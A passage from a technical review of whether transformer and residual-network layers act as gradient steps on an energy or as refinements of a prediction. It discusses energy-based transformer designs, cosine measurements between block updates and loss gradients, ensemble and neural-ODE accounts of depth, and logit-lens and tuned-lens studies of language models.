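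This can't be right as stated, because the update depends only on the differences between tokens, while the second term of E₁ depends on their distance from zero. If every token has the same nonzero state, the weighted average leaves them all unchanged, although moving them towards zero would lower E₁. The update can also raise E₁, as when three tokens with one-number states of 30, 31 and 31 move to about 30.55, 30.77 and 30.77, and E₁ goes from 1403.6 to 1404.3.

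This needs only a small correction. The update is a preconditioned gradient step on an upper bound of the first term alone, so it always lowers that term. For the full E₁, the same derivation gives an update without token i's own contribution to the numerator. Softmax attention of this kind therefore descends an energy that favours only bringing tokens together, which also matters for whether the settled states are good.

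To include the rest of the layer, Yang and colleagues simplify it. Their main derivation leaves out layer normalisation (which rescales each token to a standard size) and residual connections, which they partly cover in an appendix. They reduce the MLP to one linear map followed by a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. They treat the ReLU as a step too, since it moves the state to the nearest point without negative entries. Finally, they require symmetric weights, which leaves the fourth obstacle largely unsolved, although they cite work in which wider symmetric layers imitate asymmetric ones.

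The second obstacle leaves a permanent error. The layer takes a step on the attention energy, then a step on the MLP energy from the resulting state. At the minimum of their sum, the two gradients cancel, but neither is zero. The first step therefore moves the state away from the minimum, and the second doesn't quite bring it back because its gradient is computed at a different point.

With f = ½y² and g = ½(y − 2)², the sum f + g has its minimum at y = 1. Alternating gradient steps on f and g settle at 1.33 with step size 0.5 and at 1.05 with step size 0.1. Yang and colleagues prove that the energy decreases outside a region around the optimum, but inside that region it may fluctuate. *YuriiFormer* treats this alternation as a standard splitting scheme and classifies GPT-style blocks as one instance of it.

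Yang and colleagues also checked the energy in 12-layer models on two sets of film reviews. Averaged over 200 test samples, it fell from layer to layer, both with random weights and after 2,000 training steps. For the trained models, they replaced the pull towards zero with a pull towards the input. All these models had symmetric weights by design, so the result supports the derivation but is weak evidence about ordinary transformers. Since the energy also fell with random weights, the decrease comes from the architecture and doesn't depend on training.

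### The Energy Transformer

*Energy Transformer* (Hoover, Liang and colleagues, 2023) avoids the alternation by starting from a single energy and using whatever block its gradient gives. The energy has an attention part, which is low when each token's query matches the keys of a few other tokens. The other part, which plays the role of the MLP, is low when each token resembles some of a set of learned patterns.

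Each token appears in the attention part of the energy twice, once through its query and once through its key, so the gradient has two terms. The first is ordinary attention, with the values computed from the query and key matrices. The second, which ordinary attention lacks, moves a token's key towards the queries of the tokens that attend to it. This second term doubles the computation that attention needs, but Hoover and colleagues stress that without it the repeated updates would not be guaranteed to lower the energy.

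The design has other restrictions. Attention has no separate value matrix, and the MLP's second matrix is the transpose of its first. Attention and the MLP act on the same state at the same time, and the network repeats one block instead of stacking different ones. The block also moves each token along the gradient with respect to its normalised state. This is still a form of preconditioned descent, in which the normalisation determines in advance how distances are measured. The proof covers continuous time, but the code takes finite steps.

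The network was trained to fill in images with half the patches hidden. After 12 steps it produced plausible textures but handled global structure poorly, and in one case it failed to restore both eyes of a dog. Its gradients were easy to interpret. Attention contributed most to filling in the hidden patches early on, and the learned patterns sharpened them later. For classifying whole graphs, Hoover and colleagues stacked several blocks, so that model does not descend a single energy from start to finish.

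### Energies for text

A language model that predicts the next token can't use this design directly, because the second attention term lets later tokens change earlier ones. Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025) note in *NRGPT* that simply blocking this influence breaks the guarantee. They instead give each token its own energy, but don't hold the earlier tokens fixed.

A token's energy can rise while earlier tokens are still moving, because they change its energy landscape. The first token depends on no others, so it descends until it settles. The second token then has a fixed landscape and settles too, and so on through the text. The proof requires a specific form for the matrix that multiplies the gradient. Dehmamy and colleagues tested this on nested list operations, such as the sum of a number, a maximum and a median. Over 30 steps, every trajectory ended at a lower total energy than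 it started with, although the energy of individual tokens rose and fell. Without the constraint on the matrix, the model can learn other strategies, and the versions proven to descend aren't necessarily the best.

Xu, Couturier and colleagues stay closer to a standard transformer in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026). They freeze the incoming hidden states, copy the current token's state as x, and take one gradient step on an energy of x. The attention energy has the same logarithmic form as Ramsauer's first term. Its gradient gives standard multi-head attention if the key matrix is also used as the value matrix and the query matrix is also used as the output matrix. A similar energy gives the gated MLPs of current language models if the same matrix projects up and back down.

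These are exact gradient steps, but the claim is weaker than it sounds because the energy can depend on the state where the step begins. With that freedom, any residual block F takes one gradient step of size 1 on the energy −F(h)·x, where h is the frozen incoming state and x starts at h. Xu and colleagues make a stronger claim than this because their energies have a simple form, which restricts the weights. The claim is stronger still when they take several steps on the same frozen energy within a layer. They also add learned preconditioners, which are symmetric, but their formula doesn't force them to be positive definite, so a preconditioned step could increase the energy.

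### CRATE and sparse rate reduction

CRATE, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a transformer-like network with a more ambitious objective. It is supposed to maximise

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z | U) − λ‖Z‖₀

where Z holds the hidden states of all the tokens. R is a coding rate, roughly the number of bits needed to store the tokens at a given precision, and it is high when they are spread out. Rᶜ is the same measure after projection onto a few low-dimensional subspaces U, one for each attention head. The last term counts the nonzero entries. A good representation is therefore varied overall, compact within each subspace, and sparse.

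Each layer takes two steps. The first resembles attention and is meant to lower Rᶜ. It uses one matrix per head as query, key and value. The second, which replaces the MLP, is a step of the shrinkage algorithm on a learned dictionary.

The derivation uses approximations that can introduce large errors. The gradient of Rᶜ contains the inverse of a matrix I + M, which Yu and colleagues replace with I − M before they introduce the softmax. When z is a single number, the term to lower is ½log(1 + az²), and its gradient is az/(1 + az²). The approximation changes this to az(1 − az²), which has the wrong sign whenever az² is greater than 1. The published implementation also learns a separate output matrix for attention, which weakens the connection between the network and the objective, as learning A and B does in sparse coding. Each layer has its own subspaces and dictionary, so the objective changes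 from layer to layer.

Yu and colleagues measured the compression term and the share of nonzero entries in a trained model, and found that both mostly fell with depth. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues, however, write that unrolled transformers, including CRATE, behave non-monotonically across layers once trained. They argue that this happens because nothing guarantees that the learned weights satisfy the conditions for descent, and because training optimises the final loss, which the unrolled algorithm was not designed to take into account. The two findings are compatible, since a quantity can fall overall and still rise at some layers, but the objective then describes the trained network's overall tendency rather than each of its steps.

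### Descending on the answer itself

Energy-Based Transformers, from Gladstone and colleagues (2025), put almost no restriction on the weights. The network takes a context and a candidate prediction and returns one number, the energy of the pair. To predict, the system starts from a random candidate, computes the gradient of the energy with respect to that candidate, takes a step to lower the energy, and repeats. Training runs the same few steps and compares the final candidate with the true answer.

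These are explicit gradient steps on a function that doesn't contain the answer, so the description is literally true. But they update the prediction, not the hidden state. Each evaluation of the energy runs an ordinary transformer from first layer to last, and nobody claims that its layers minimise anything. Each step also needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so inference takes a lot of computation. Dehmamy and colleagues describe a further difficulty with text. The model has to keep separate copies of observed and predicted tokens, with carefully designed attention masks, or information about the answer leaks into the prediction.

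### Training the layers to improve

Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues leave the architecture mostly unchanged and instead constrain training, requiring the average loss after each layer to be lower than after the previous one by a set fraction. The training algorithm adds a penalty for each layer that violates this constraint and adjusts the size of the penalties during training.

In RoBERTa, a 24-layer language model, ordinary training on film reviews left the loss high until the last few layers, with a spike at layer 19. With the constraints, the loss fell smoothly across the layers. The constrained model also lost less accuracy when the researchers added noise to its inputs. They repeated the experiment, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions. A GPT-5 judge preferred the constrained model's answers 50% of the time on clean inputs and about 70% of the time with heavy noise. Yang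 and colleagues' unrolled transformer, however, gained little on text, and on video denoising the constraints improved robustness in five of nine cases and slightly reduced it in one.

The constraints make the average loss fall with depth, so predictions improve, but they don't turn the layers into gradient steps on an energy available at inference.

### What the restrictions cost

Dehmamy and colleagues provide the most informative comparison, because they also trained a model that repeats one ordinary block not derived from an energy. All three models below had the same width and 12 layers or repetitions, and were trained on the same web text.

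| Model | Parameters | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, separate blocks | 124 million | 2.921 |
| GPT, one repeated block | 85 million | 3.454 |
| NRGPT, one repeated block with an energy | 90 million | 3.467 |

Using an energy barely reduces quality here, since the difference of 0.013 between the last two rows is smaller than the variation between training runs. Nearly all of the loss of quality appears when one block is repeated. Part of that loss must be due to size, because the standard GPT has 38% more parameters than NRGPT. Dehmamy and colleagues also found NRGPT more sensitive to training settings, and its competitive versions needed slightly more computation than standard transformers.

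Xu and colleagues' design doesn't have to repeat one block across the whole network, and they report that its layers can match Llama-style baselines at around a hundred million parameters, despite the tied matrices. That fits the idea that sharing weights across depth is the constraint that hurts performance. With about 22 million parameters each, CRATE classified roughly 71% of ImageNet correctly and a standard vision transformer roughly 72%.

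The Energy Transformer did well on graphs. When trained on 1% of the labels in a social network dataset, it scored 79.1 at detecting anomalous accounts, against 64.3 for a graph transformer and 75.9 for the best specialised method. With 40% of the labels, the specialised method was slightly ahead, 83.9 to 83.5. These comparisons don't hold the number of parameters fixed, so they show that the design is competitive on such tasks but not what the energy contributes.

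Gladstone and colleagues report that Energy-Based Transformers have a scaling rate up to 35% higher than a strong standard transformer's. The scaling rate is how fast a model improves as it grows or trains on more data. A model with a higher rate can still be worse at every size tested, so this result is more a forecast about larger models than a comparison at equal size.

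## Do ordinary residual networks descend their loss from block to block?

Most residual networks have no built-in energy function. Their designers leave the weight matrices unconstrained and train them only to get the final output right. The blocks could still have learned something close to descent, and the training loss is the obvious candidate for the objective.

### Where the idea came from

The idea began with the finding that removing almost any single layer from a trained residual network barely changes its accuracy. This was puzzling because, if each layer builds new features out of the previous layer's, removing one should ruin everything after it. The refinement view of Greff and colleagues explains the finding. If all the blocks in a stage (a group whose hidden states have the same size) work on the same features, a block still receives the kind of input it was trained on if the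 block before it is removed, only a rougher version.

This implies that the difference between a feature's current value and its target, the value it is approaching, should average zero over many inputs. In a 50-layer network, measured on 5,000 validation images, the average difference was close to zero in the first three stages, and the spread shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage, the features were below their targets on average. The shrinking spread is weak evidence if the target is the stage's own output, because a random walk also tends to get closer to its end point with each step.

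*Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* (Liao and Poggio, 2016) pointed out that a residual network whose blocks all share weights is a recurrent network that applies one block repeatedly. Liao and Poggio conjectured that residual networks work well because they approximate recurrent computation. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, networks with shared weights kept most of the accuracy, although each repetition needed its own normalisation statistics (the averages and spreads used to rescale activations).

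Neither paper predicted which way the updates should point.

### Why training favours downhill blocks

Jastrzębski and colleagues derived a prediction from a first-order expansion. Let L(z) be the loss from applying the network's final classifier directly to the state z. If a block's output F(z) is small, then

L(z + F(z)) ≈ L(z) + F(z)·∇L(z)

The dot product is negative if F(z) points partly down the gradient. Applying this to one block after another, starting from a state z₁, gives

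final loss ≈ L(z₁) + F₁(z₁)·∇L(z₁) + F₂(z₂)·∇L(z₂) + …

Training lowers the left-hand side, which it can do by making the dot products negative. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that training encourages each block to take a gradient step.

That conclusion is too strong. The formula constrains only the sum over blocks, so one block can increase the loss if the others compensate. Under the formula, a longer output can also lower the loss as much as a better-aimed one, at least until the output is too long for the approximation to hold. The formula doesn't require F to be parallel or proportional to the gradient.

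Conversely, the formula implies that a small block that lowers the loss must have a negative dot product with the gradient, because no other term could have lowered the loss. With a linear classifier and the usual cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class), this is true of blocks of any size, because the loss is convex in z and so never falls below its tangent. Finding negative dot products therefore adds rather little to finding that predictions improve with depth.

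### What the blocks did on small images

In the main test, Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between each block's output and the loss gradient in ResNet-110, which has 54 residual blocks in three stages, and in three other image networks. The average cosine was negative for every block, on both training and validation images, and more negative for later blocks. At the last block of ResNet-110 it was about −0.1.

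In two of the networks, the first block's output was up to twice as long as the state it received, and removing that block made accuracy collapse. Most later blocks changed the state only slightly and could be removed with little loss of accuracy. The difference between early and late blocks was smaller in ResNet-110 and the fourth network. Jastrzębski and colleagues say that early blocks mainly build a representation and later ones refine it. This limits the descent account to part of the network.

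They then looked at borderline images, where a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the answer between right and wrong. The last blocks corrected a good share of these, but somewhat raised the loss on images that were already right. Training loss fell at each of the last five blocks, while test loss rose after the final one.

If the last block takes steps down a loss, repeating it should lower the loss further. Plain repetition made the activations explode, so Jastrzębski and colleagues scaled the block's output down and ran it 20 extra times. Training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.001. On the test set, accuracy on about 51 borderline images rose from 43% to 53%, a gain of roughly five images out of 10,000. Test loss went up, even though the cosines between the block's output and the loss gradient stayed negative throughout, meaning that the block's steps still pointed partly downhill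 on average.

When all blocks from the fifth onwards in each stage shared weights during training, ResNet-110 did worse on validation images than an ordinary 38-layer network with about as many parameters. This conflicts with Liao and Poggio's result, though they had compared shallower networks. Jastrzębski and colleagues traced the failure to activations that explode at the start of training because the same operation repeatedly amplifies them. To fix this, they gave each repetition its own normalisation and started the scale of its output low.

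| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-38 | about 0.57 million | 6.99% |
| ResNet-110, shared and fixed | about 0.57 million | 6.62% |
| ResNet-182, shared and fixed | about 0.58 million | 6.97% |
| ResNet-110, unshared | about 1.73 million | 6.13% |

The fixed version does slightly better than a network of the same size, but most of that gain is gone at 182 layers. On CIFAR-100, the extra repetitions did help slightly. Each repetition has its own normalisation, so the blocks aren't quite the same function, and even these networks don't strictly repeat one update.

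### How much descent is a cosine of −0.1?

A cosine of −1 would mean the block moves straight down the gradient, and 0 would mean it moves perpendicular to the gradient. At −0.1, the move is only about six degrees past perpendicular. The downhill part makes up 1% of the move's squared length. A step of the same length straight down the gradient would lower the loss ten times as much, to first order. Even the spiral, which follows no gradient, had a cosine of −0.45.

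Chance doesn't explain it, though, because two random directions in the 4,096-dimensional state of ResNet-110's last stage typically have a cosine of about 0.016. So the training pressure in the expansion is real, but it accounts for a small part of what the block does.

The rest might be descent under a different metric, but the metric would have to be extreme. To turn a gradient this far, a fixed preconditioner P has to stretch some directions about 400 times as much as others.

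In transformers the angle is even closer to perpendicular. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with 32 layers. At every layer the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time, but its size never exceeded 0.05. The angle was therefore within three degrees of perpendicular, and at most 0.25% of the update's squared length pointed downhill.

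Belrose and colleagues compared this with random vectors of the same size. They treated the states of all 2,048 tokens in a text as one vector of about 8.4 million numbers. In a space that large, 95% of random pairs have a cosine above −0.0006, and nearly all the measured values were below that. But random vectors are a weak baseline because hidden states are far from random. As Belrose and colleagues note, a few dimensions often have very high variance. A fairer baseline would be the same layer's output on a different text, which would show how much of the alignment depends on the input.

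Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on a transformer in 2025 or 2026. Papers still use the phrase "iterative inference", but usually in a weaker sense. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, uses it to mean that each layer refines the existing representation to improve the prediction, and does not mention a gradient step. Recent studies of layer updates use other measures. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026), for instance, compares each update with an approximation that handles every token separately.

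### A gradient that needs the label

The label objection raised earlier applies to all of these cosines, but there is a good reply. A classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities p. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is

p − y

where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Now suppose that the input leaves some doubt about the label, and that the classes have probabilities q given the input. Averaged over the possible labels, y becomes q, so the average gradient is

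p − q

This depends only on the input and the current prediction. A network can estimate q, and cross-entropy training teaches it to do exactly that.

The reply also applies to earlier blocks. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) describes the gradient at an earlier layer as the final layer's gradient carried back through every later block. Each block multiplies the gradient by a matrix that doesn't depend on the label, so averaging over labels gives the same kind of result at any depth.

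For example, suppose the network predicts p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the true probabilities are q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The ideal update to the logits is in the direction q − p = (0.1, −0.1, 0). The cosine between this update and the loss gradient is −0.97 if the label is the first class, 0.99 if it is the second, and 0.19 if it is the third. The average, weighted by q, is −0.46. So even an ideal update for the average loss can have an average cosine well above −1, and here it increases the loss for 30% of the labels.

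Some of the weakness of the measured cosines may therefore be unavoidable. This explanation fits Pythia better than CIFAR-10, because the next word of a text is often uncertain, while most CIFAR-10 pictures clearly belong to one class. Measuring the angle to p − q instead of p − y, using a stronger model to estimate q, would help to separate the unavoidable part from the rest.

However, if the network already had its best estimate of q, it could output that estimate and stop. An energy that pulls p towards the network's own final estimate is the circular kind, which fits any network. The reply is more interesting if each block extracts new evidence from the hidden state and moves the prediction towards that block's improved estimate. But then the target changes from block to block, so there is no single energy that the whole forward pass descends.

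A block could also produce negative cosines without the label by making the network more confident in its current answer. Its update would then point downhill on every image that the network already classifies correctly, which for ResNet-110 is about 94% of the test set. Added confidence can't be the full explanation, because it never changes which class comes first, and the last blocks do correct some borderline images. But an average cosine can't distinguish added confidence from better evidence.

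### An ensemble of short paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, explained the tolerance to damage without any refinement. The output of two residual blocks is

z + F₁(z) + F₂(z + F₁(z))

Information can go through both blocks, through either one, or around both, which makes four paths. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ. On this view the network is like a committee that averages many shallow networks, and losing a few members does little harm. (If the blocks are linear, the output is exactly a sum over paths. If they aren't, F₂ receives a mixture that doesn't separate, so the committee is partly a metaphor.)

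Veit and colleagues deleted single blocks from a trained 110-layer residual network. The deletions had no noticeable effect, except for blocks that change the size of the state. In VGG, which has no residual connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. The residual network's error rose smoothly as more blocks were deleted or shuffled. With ten of the 54 blocks deleted, it was around 20%, up from about 6%.

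They also found that nearly all the training gradient comes through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. A network that used only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch of training images did as well as the full network, with an error of 5.96% compared with 6.10% for the full one. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, add that the effective paths get longer as training proceeds. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) replaced depth with width. A 14-layer network with ten functions side by side in each block had an error of 6.42%, about the same as 110-layer networks with as many parameters (6.37% and 6.61%). At eight layers the error rose to 7.37%.

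These results show that a residual network doesn't strictly need every block to run in order, but they are consistent with the blocks descending a loss. In the first worked example, ten identical gradient steps end 0.003 from the minimum. Deleting one step leaves the state 0.006 away, and shuffling the steps changes nothing. Small steps can also be computed in parallel, since the gradient hardly changes from one step to the next.

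Self-repair, the finding that later layers of language models partly make up for damage to earlier ones, doesn't decide between iterative inference and the ensemble account either. *Is One Layer Enough?* counts it as support for iterative inference, because later layers correct earlier errors. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) counts it as support for the ensemble account, because it reveals parallel paths.

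### A flow without an energy

The other rival treats depth as time. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, start from the fact that z + F(z) looks like one step of Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer. With more and smaller steps, the state would follow a smooth path

dz/dt = f(z, t)

where a network computes the velocity f. They built models that solve this equation directly. On handwritten digits, one of them had an error of 0.42%, against 0.41% for a residual network with almost three times as many parameters.

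The velocity f can be any reasonably smooth function and doesn't have to be the gradient of anything. The spiral is as valid a differential equation as steepest descent. So even if a residual network matched a smooth flow perfectly, we still wouldn't know whether the network descends an energy.

The match isn't guaranteed either. *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* (2020) proposes that a residual network that is an Euler integrator should behave like one when it learns a known differential equation. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, worked out when the comparison fails. For example, suppose a network has N blocks whose weights alternate between −1 and 1, and each block adds its squared weight, divided by N, to the state. Every block adds 1/N, so the state moves by 1 in total. A smooth flow has to pass through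 the weights in between, whose squares are smaller, so it moves by only 1/3. Adding blocks doesn't close the gap, because the weights of neighbouring blocks stay just as far apart.

Sander and colleagues prove that the match improves with depth if the blocks are linear, neighbouring blocks start out similar, and the initial loss is small. But they could not train a standard 101-layer image network with a method that reconstructs earlier states by running the flow backwards. They also trained a 300-layer network on the function −x²/2 and found that the paths of different inputs crossed, which the paths of a differential equation can't do.

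The three accounts differ mainly in how neighbouring updates should relate to each other:

| Account | Neighbouring updates | Can the flow rotate? | Effect of shuffling blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gradient steps on one energy | Nearly parallel | No | None, if the step size is constant |
| Smooth differential equation | Nearly parallel | Yes | Depends on how much f changes with depth |
| Ensemble | Weakly related | Yes | Small |

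Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. In the middle layers of Pythia models, each update turned the hidden state by a similar small angle, which was roughly inversely proportional to the model's depth. That fits both a smooth flow and an ensemble, but neighbouring updates were only weakly correlated, which doesn't fit a smooth flow.

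Liu and colleagues also estimated how loss depends on depth, using about 200 data points from an earlier family of models. The part of the loss due to limited depth fell roughly as 1 over the depth to the power 1.2, give or take 0.3. Averaging independent errors would give a power of about 1. In small networks trained to imitate a smooth 128-block network, the power started near 1 but rose to 3 with enough training. When the imitated network had unrelated blocks, the power stayed near 1. They conclude that most layers of language models work like an ensemble. The power alone can't show this, because an undertrained smooth network also has a power near 1, so much of their argument depends on the weak correlations. New measurements by Fernando and Guitchounts also suggest this for Llama, where the coupling between the computations of adjacent blocks is only 1.2 times the chance level. In OLMo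 it is 3.8 times chance, though still low, at 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This is evidence against small steps on one fixed energy, but large steps could look quite different. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares four language models and finds that in two of them, adjacent layers tend to write opposing vectors through the first two-thirds of the network. One layer could be undoing another's mistakes, or the layers could be descending an energy with steps that overshoot. In the first worked example, a step size of 1.5 takes the state from 0 to 4.5, back to 2.25 and then to 3.375. Each step reverses direction, yet the energy falls every time. Telling the two explanations apart would require the loss gradient at each layer, but the paper compares the layers only with each other.

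## Do language models refine a prediction until it settles?

Refinement is easier to observe in language models than in image classifiers, because researchers can convert the hidden state after any layer into a prediction of the next token. If the layers refine a prediction until it settles, these intermediate predictions should approach the final one and change less in the later layers.

### Reading a prediction early

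The last operation in a language model normalises the final hidden state and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist applied this operation to GPT-2's intermediate hidden states and called the method the logit lens. The version of GPT-2 in the post has 48 layers, and each token's state is a list of 1,600 numbers.

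Many of the intermediate predictions made sense. After "an aut", the top guess was "oreceptor" at some layers and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the top guess changed from "million" to a comma, although the text continued with "billion". The first layers often gave nonsense, and the next ones gave words of roughly the right kind. The prediction was often close to the final one long before the last layer. In one exception, a text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", and the model correctly predicted the second "plasma" but ranked it low until the last few layers.

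A network could rotate its state at every layer and still compute the same output, and the lens would then show only noise. Nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Residual connections make it easy to keep the same encoding from layer to layer, and weight decay, a training penalty on the squares of the weights, favours many small changes over one large one. Splitting a change of size 1 into ten changes of size 0.1 lowers the sum of squares from 1 to 0.1. If that explanation is right, predictions would change gradually whether or not the layers reduce some objective.

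The logit lens works badly for other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. The lens was also systematically biased towards some words. In most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, its average prediction differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits.

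Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer. It replaces the state z with

Az + b

before applying the output operation. The matrix A compensates for changes in how the layers represent information, and b stands in for the average contribution of the layers still to come. Belrose and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and trained A and b to make the decoded prediction match the model's final prediction. In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the decoded predictions then approached the final one smoothly, and each successive layer had a lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the actual next token.

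Predictions improve with depth on average, but not on every input. Belrose and colleagues also gave three models prompts that contained wrongly labelled examples of a task, and decoded the answers at each layer. Accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one, so the later layers moved the prediction towards the final output but away from the correct answer.

### Whose guess is it?

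A readable prediction at layer 20 shows that the state contains information from which a simple formula can predict the output, but the model doesn't necessarily use that information as a guess to refine. Suppose a network squares its input and holds a state of two numbers, (a, b), and its output operation uses only a. The first block stores the square in b, and the second copies b into a. For an input of 3, the state goes from (0, 0) to (0, 9), then (9, 9). After the first block, the logit lens gives 0, while a tuned lens can learn to read b and give 9. Neither reading is wrong, but the network never had a rough answer that it then improved.

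An early prediction can also come from the lens rather than the model. If a layer's state contains no useful information about the next token, a tuned lens does best by ignoring the state and outputting the average of the model's final predictions, which favours common tokens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes language models as "early statistical guessers" because the top-ranked predictions in early layers are mostly very common tokens, which later layers overturn. A tuned lens would show the same pattern even if the early layers made no guess.

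Belrose and colleagues ran two causal tests. First, they found the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens's prediction and erased them one at a time. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that affected the lens most also tended to affect the model's output most, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Then, in Pythia 160M, they replaced the part of the hidden state along the ten most influential directions with values from another text. The lens's prediction and the model's output tended to shift in the same way, especially at later layers.

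These tests rule out the lens relying on information irrelevant to the output. They don't show that later layers respond to the guess, because residual connections carry a change in the state to the output even if it has no effect on the later layers' updates. In iterative optimisation, each step depends on the result of the previous one. To test whether that happens in a language model, researchers have to change the state and measure how the later updates change.

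### Missing and misplaced layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models and, separately, swapped neighbouring ones. On a million tokens of text, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original accuracy without retraining, and models with more layers were more robust. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so the order of these layers matters less than their presence.

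Without the first layer, however, the models spread their predictions over a huge number of tokens. Lad and colleagues say that the last layer is also essential, at least in Pythia, but Belrose and colleagues deleted each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn and found that only the first was crucial. How well models tolerate losing layers also depends on the task. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) notes that earlier studies consistently found mathematics to be more fragile. In one, removing half the layers had no significant effect on a broad multiple-choice test but did affect maths.

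Csordás and colleagues ran maths word problems through language models, mostly Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's update changed, relative to its normal size. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later updates a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little but affected the final prediction about as much. The late layers therefore seem to make separate contributions to the prediction.

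That is hard to reconcile with a descent that settles. If we skip the first of 40 gradient steps of size 0.1 on the energy in the first worked example, every later step is 11% larger because the state is further from the minimum. These increases nearly make up for the missing step, and the state ends at 1.6% of its original distance from the minimum instead of 1.5%. In Llama, the effect on the final prediction suggests that the later layers compensate much less, though they may compensate in part, as studies of self-repair have found.

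Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers only for the earlier tokens of a text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping any layer in the second half of the network, except for a few near the top, had almost no effect. Information that later tokens need is apparently in place by the middle of the network, and the remaining layers mostly work on the current token's prediction.

### Different layers, different jobs

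If a forward pass were a single descent, every layer would do the same kind of work. Lad and colleagues propose four stages instead, based on eight models:

| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines pieces of words and names | Attention focuses on the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds up meaning from context | Logit-lens predictions barely improve, though other studies find that more facts become decodable |
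| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens appear from about the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features that add noise | Neurons that lower particular scores outnumber those that raise them |

Only the last two stages look like refinement of a prediction, though in Pythia the logit-lens prediction sometimes becomes less certain in the final layers. Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis. The boundaries between them are fuzzy, and averages over many tokens may hide what happens to particular kinds of token.

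*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) divides the layers differently. In its account, roughly the first 20% mix information between tokens. From there to about 85% of the depth, most mixing stops and the representations are compressed. The last 15% refine the prediction.

Changes in the length of the first token's state vector mark the boundaries. This token is usually a marker for the start of the text. Early in the network, its state grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 times its previous length. Many attention heads then put most of their weight on this token. Its value vector is close to zero, so those heads add almost nothing to the other tokens. In Pythia 410M, the change happens at layer 5 for every input.

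Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the cause by removing the first MLP layer's contribution to that one token in Llama 3 8B. The token's state no longer grew out of proportion, and the share of heads that focused on it fell from at least 85% to zero. The entropy of the hidden states, which the researchers used to measure compression, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

The experiment is convincing about attention but less so about compression. The entropy is computed over all the tokens' states together, so one very long state can dominate it. If 99 tokens have perpendicular states of length 1, their entropy is about 6.6 bits. Adding one perpendicular state of length 1,000 lowers it to about 0.002 bits, although the 99 tokens are as spread out as before. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that the first token's length drives the entropy in the compressed layers, so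 a low entropy is weak evidence about the tokens that carry the content.

Their comparison of tasks doesn't depend on this measure. When they decoded the hidden states with the logit lens, perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from over 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end, and in several models the sharpest improvement came in the last phase. On multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of larger models stayed roughly flat until 40% to 60% of the depth and then rose steeply. But the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the hidden states at each layer peaked between 25% and 75% of the depth and then declined. The hidden states can therefore become more useful for predicting the next token while becoming less useful for classification.

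It is still unclear how general the three phases are. The baseline transformer in *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) fits them, but the paper suggests that models with gated attention, which can reduce each layer's attention output depending on the input, may not need a sharp compression phase. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary model as a control and found that its stages differed from those of older models. They attribute the difference to recent changes in architecture. Still, none of these studies found a model whose layers all repeat one operation.

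### States that grow

A state that approaches a fixed point moves less and less. Csordás and colleagues compared the length of each layer's update in Llama 3.1 70B with the length of the state it was added to. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, then dropped sharply around the middle, which could look like settling.

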